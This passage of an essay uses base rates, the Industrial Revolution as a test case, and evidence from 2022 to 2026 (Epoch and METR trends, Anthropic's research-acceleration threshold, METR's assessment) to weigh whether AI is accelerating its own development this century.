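Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation that published Davidson's report, points out in *This Can't Go On* that an economy growing by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years of such growth, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

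Some readers objected that people can value things more and more highly without using more matter. Karnofsky grants that such an economy is imaginable, but argues that it would take far more change than has happened in all of history so far. If he is right, the economy can grow as fast as it has this century for at most about 82 centuries, unless it shrinks in between. At some point growth must slow, collapse, or speed up and hit the limits sooner.

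This makes at least one turning point in economic growth close to certain but doesn't give a date. If the change were equally likely to come in any of the 82 centuries, the chance for this one would be 1 in 82. Karnofsky suspects it will come sooner, because growth has sped up over thousands of years and a curve fitted to that history reaches infinity this century. He takes infinity here to mean the fastest growth possible before the limits, and notes that researchers dispute the shape of the curve. The hyperbola that fits the Royal Navy's ships also reached infinity, in about 1869, but the ships stopped following it.

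MacAskill calls fast growth the strongest argument for thinking the present unusually influential, because a society that invents things quickly is more likely to find the few inventions that matter most. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the most influential century is one of the 82 fastest-growing, which include this one, and that otherwise it is equally likely to be any of 10,000 centuries. The chance that it is this century then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 760. MacAskill still objects that fast growth does not favour this century over the next few, and someone deciding whether to save needs to know how this century compares with those.

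### England in 1800

The Industrial Revolution is a test case for the assumption that any given period is unlikely to be a turning point. The historian E. A. Wrigley counts it as one of the two greatest changes in human society since people lived by hunting and gathering. Yet he finds in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that most people living through it did not notice it, and that the three leading economists of the age, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, dismissed the possibility of such a change.

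They had a good argument that growth would stop. Production needs labour, capital and land, and only land is limited. Land supplied food, wool, timber, and the firewood and charcoal used for heat. A growing economy would have to farm poorer land or work the good land harder, so the returns to labour and capital would fall until growth stopped. Ricardo wrote in 1817 that the laws of nature would make this condition permanent.

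Contemporaries had seen growth. By the end of the seventeenth century, the coal trade down the east coast used about half the merchant fleet's tonnage. Times Higher Education's *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, a review of Wrigley's essays, notes that Richard Cantillon had observed rising incomes early in the eighteenth century. But the Netherlands had also grown rich in the seventeenth century and then faltered, and people expected England to falter too.

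Growth was also too slow to change their minds. Wrigley calls the pace of change before 1850 "more often measured than hectic", and most of the usual indicators rose much faster afterwards. Modern estimates put growth in British output per person well below 1% a year in the late eighteenth century, so a single bad harvest could hide several years of growth.

Energy use gave a clearer signal. The figures below are worked out from Wrigley's estimates for England and Wales on VoxEU.

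| Half-century ending in | Coal use multiplied by | All energy use multiplied by | Coal's share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–59 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 1700–09 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 50% |
| 1750–59 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 61% |
| 1800–09 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 92% |

Someone watching only coal in 1800 would have seen little new, because coal use had grown almost as fast in the early seventeenth century. Total energy use did speed up, largely because coal now supplied most of it after two centuries of growing much faster than the total. But historians compiled these totals only recently, so nobody in 1800 had them.

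The economists' mistake resembles Rutherford's. Their argument was sound for an economy that ran on each year's plant growth, but they applied it to every economy. By the time Ricardo invoked the laws of nature, coal was supplying around four-fifths of the country's energy. In his defence, coal did not grow food, and some economic historians still doubt that it was essential to the Industrial Revolution. Wrigley also argues that economic growth was new only in that it didn't stop, which nobody could have observed in 1800. By his account, Karl Marx's generation was the first to fully understand the change.

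A careful person in 1800 should have thought lasting growth unlikely, but well short of impossible. About a hundred centuries had passed since farming began, the only earlier change on that scale, so Laplace's rule gives about 1% for the next century. But coal was cheap, and James Watt had been selling steam engines for about a quarter of a century. Suppose, for illustration, that cheap coal and working engines were ten times as likely at the start of a lasting transformation as at other times. The 1% then becomes about 9%. The same evidence gives only 0.1% if we start with a uniform prior over 10,000 centuries.

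This test favours Laplace's rule because it uses only the century in which the transformation happened. Someone who had applied the rule in every century since farming began would have expected about four such transformations before 1800, and there were none. The two priors assign almost the same probability to the whole record, 1 in 10,302 for Laplace's rule and 1 in 10,000 for the uniform prior.

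Anyone asking the same question now can count the Industrial Revolution as one real success in about 102 centuries. The rule adds two imaginary observations, one of them a success, so the chance of another change on that scale in a given century is 2 in 104, or about 1 in 52. Counting from the origin of our species, with farming and industry as two successes, gives about 1 in 670. To raise the first figure to even odds, a forecaster would need evidence about 50 times as likely in a century of transformation as in an ordinary one. Raising the second would take evidence nearly 700 times as likely. MacAskill's claim about the most influential people ever would need evidence at least 100 million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false.

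## Artificial intelligence, 2022–2026: testing for an acceleration

Anyone who expects artificial intelligence to transform this century needs evidence strong enough to overcome a low prior probability. Most of the evidence people have offered since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 concerns speed. They argue that AI is improving faster than before, partly because AI systems now do some of the research. At the end of 2026, people with the same measurements still disagreed about both claims.

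### Forecasts that came due

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. About half were experts in subjects such as AI, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. In the tournament, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

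The outcome badly surprised both groups, though the experts had given it nearly four times the probability that the other group did. But people quote this question because its outcome was startling. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers all 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025, on subjects from carbon capture to nuclear weapons. Across those 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

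Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code within six months. That did not happen, though Amodei has not conceded that he was wrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published the next month, described AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. When its authors graded their predictions for 2025, they judged that measured progress had been very roughly 65% as fast as they had described.

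### A bend in the line

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to about 15. To make this comparison, the group extended the series back to December 2021, and it warns that the values before 2023 are highly uncertain. The slower period lasted little more than two years, so errors in the early scores could change the estimated acceleration considerably.

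Choosing the date of a break after looking at the data also weakens the evidence. Suppose progress has been steady apart from random scatter. An analyst who tests one date, fixed in advance, at the usual 5% level will wrongly find a break one time in twenty. If she tests every date in the middle 70% of a long series and reports the strongest result, she will wrongly find a break about a third of the time in the simplest case, a change in an average. The search also exaggerates the size of the change, because it favours dates where the scatter makes the change look larger.

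Epoch AI also ran a stricter test, comparing several curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of an acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures. The best description used two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep, so their arrival looks like both a discontinuity and a turning point. However, Epoch knew about reasoning models when it chose to separate them, so the result still depends partly on hindsight.

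The dates don't quite fit this explanation, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the bend in Epoch AI's index. But fitted dates can easily be wrong by a few months, which is a good reason not to look for a separate cause in April 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. The index therefore shows one acceleration across the industry and no sign of a second.

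The index also has no natural unit. As with IQ, the distance between two scores depends on the statistical model behind the scale, and spacing the scores differently could make the bend in the trend disappear.

### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to understand. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's January 2026 table shows how much the trend depends on the starting point. The last column is calculated from the doubling times.

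| Models released since | Horizon doubles every | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The faster trend has better support than a break noticed only in hindsight. METR's original report had already suggested, from only six data points, that progress might have sped up in 2024. The essay *METR Time Horizons* points out that the January update included a separate estimate from models released in 2025 alone. Those models were new evidence, and they also gave a doubling time of around three and a half months.

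The horizon's growth did not clearly speed up again after that. In Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, is slightly above the existing trend but well within the margin of error. On a stricter measure, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, Opus 4.6 is almost exactly on the trend.

METR soon lost the ability to check reliably for an acceleration. By April 2026 the best model had a horizon of roughly 17 hours, but, as Globaia notes, METR regards values above 16 hours as less reliable. To estimate a horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, then finds the length at which the curve predicts 50% success. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to locate that length precisely, and it could be 16 hours or 60. A sudden acceleration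 would take models past the longest tasks sooner, so the measure is least reliable when people most need it to detect one.

### A sign chosen in advance

Anthropic committed to a definition of accelerating research in its safety policy before it announced that it had met that definition. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the policy's threshold for AI-assisted research in detail. Anthropic must observe or expect two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against both the fastest sustained progress it made before AI contributed much and the progress it would expect now without AI's help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must look likely to bring still greater acceleration.

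The company also publishes an R&D Automation Index, its estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if Claude leads a quarter of the work, the research as a whole may not go any faster if the other three-quarters slows it down.

Anthropic was right to fix the threshold in advance, but it holds the data and decides whether the threshold has been crossed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding on automated research. Among other faults, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence.

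In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. It was less sure in the private version, writing that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model in September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more and did not find a sustained doubling.

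On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

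Allowing expectations to count is sensible, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time the progress shows up in test scores. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might recognise an acceleration only afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. However, nobody outside the company can check its expectations. Anthropic hasn't published which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

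### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. Anthropic did not pay for the work but let METR use its models for free. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

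The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 as METR varied its methods.

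Toby Ord reads the scores differently. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that when Ord allowed for such a jump, the trend was only about 1.4 times as steep as before. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, also fitted a jump at Mythos and got a slope 1.63 times the old one.

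| Reading of the scores | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR, with unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| dprkay, after removing a jump | 1.63 |
| Ord, after removing a jump | About 1.4 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |

It is hard to tell these readings apart from a single year of scores. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. If the trend had instead risen to 21 points a year, with a single jump of 8 points, scores would also rise by 29 points in the first year, but by only 21 in the second unless there was another jump.

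The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR published. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025, so each company seems to have doubled its pace once. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to AI helping with research, because the systems of 2024 weren't good enough, so Anthropic may simply have learned to train reasoning models well a year after OpenAI did.

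METR concedes that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that Anthropic's earlier rate may have been unusually low. But it guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. A new training method or a burst of hiring could have started the speed-up, but would less easily explain why it lasted. This answer is reasonable, though nostalgebraist could reply that OpenAI's faster pace lasted too.

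METR's 80% also bears on the threshold. If it means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and AI has raised that to 1.9 times, an increase by a factor of only 1.6. By these central estimates, Anthropic's observed progress is nearly double its past rate but well short of double the rate it would manage without AI. The margin of error is wide enough that the threshold may or may not have been met.

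Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. However, her summary of the policy uses only the comparison with the past.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal poll answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

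In July, METR (2026) had published a calculation that tried to allow for this difference. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24. In one standard economic model, a researcher who used to spend half her time coding and now produces eight times as much code gets √8, or about 2.8, times as much done overall. This assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some METR researchers disagreed with the conclusion.

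The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has replied to critics of the graph that it was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but the part that Anthropic left in. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to achieve it, but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

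Outsiders therefore have to take METR's word for much of its conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That makes their report fairly credible, because people are more believable when they report something they doubted than when they report what they were looking for. But METR says its own researchers were uncertain how to interpret the evidence, and readers cannot tell whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

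### Does the loop sustain itself?

AI could double the pace of research once and then have no further effect. Progress will keep accelerating only if improvements multiply, as fissions do in the uranium pile that Yudkowsky uses as a comparison. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will be able to do all the research sooner than he had believed, and more moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

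Rodriguez describes a self-sustaining loop in which two years of progress would take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. However many steps follow the first, they never total more than 12 months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12), so a simple extrapolation can put superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. Cotra reaches a similar date if the acceleration compounds. The pattern resembles the hyperbola that fitted the Royal Navy's ships, but it relies on even less data, since Anthropic has shown at most one doubling of pace.

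METR found signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. It saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress within a year, but it had little confidence in that finding because its understanding of these limits changed several times during the investigation.

The philosopher David Thorstad made the general case against a self-sustaining loop in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists estimate, for example, that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A process also can't go faster than its slowest essential step. Thorstad is right that improvement doesn't automatically produce further improvement, but an 18-fold rise over four decades is only about 7% a year. If AI increases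 research effort much faster than that, the growing difficulty of finding ideas may not prevent an acceleration.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the tests are misleading because their tasks need answers that a computer can mark, whereas real research is messier. He instead uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on the work that employees give to AI. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend had predicted.

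Naam and METR may both be right. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures, while METR studied only Anthropic and limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Whether *AI 2027* was too fast or too slow therefore depends on which of its predictions is scored. It is still well ahead of events on Naam's data, but it predicted that AI research would reach its present pace only in early 2027, which was several months too late.

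### Has anybody agreed on a sign?

Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that people would not agree on any signal short of a working AGI. METR's findings changed some minds. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of AI, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and said afterwards that he had been seriously wrong. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, went through public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by it. Ord and Naam were not persuaded that the evidence meant as much as others thought. Even Mowshowitz, who considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility, worries in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people are overreacting.

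Amodei had already urged AI companies on 12 September to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei said that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to. He announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and asked Congress to impose a delay of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer.

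Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical, noting that Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier. Nobody outside the company had seen the original training date, so nobody could confirm that it had moved. The author still believes Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk also makes the company's claim to have met its threshold somewhat more credible, although an expectation about future models is hard to prove false.

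Yudkowsky's prediction has held so far, but it was a fairly safe one. People rarely agree on what a measurement means when so much money and power depend on it, and they would probably disagree whether or not AI was at a turning point. His psychological explanation has held up less well. In the smoke experiment, people stayed in their seats because everybody around them seemed calm. By late 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were saying publicly that development should slow down, so a worried person no longer had much reason to fear looking foolish.
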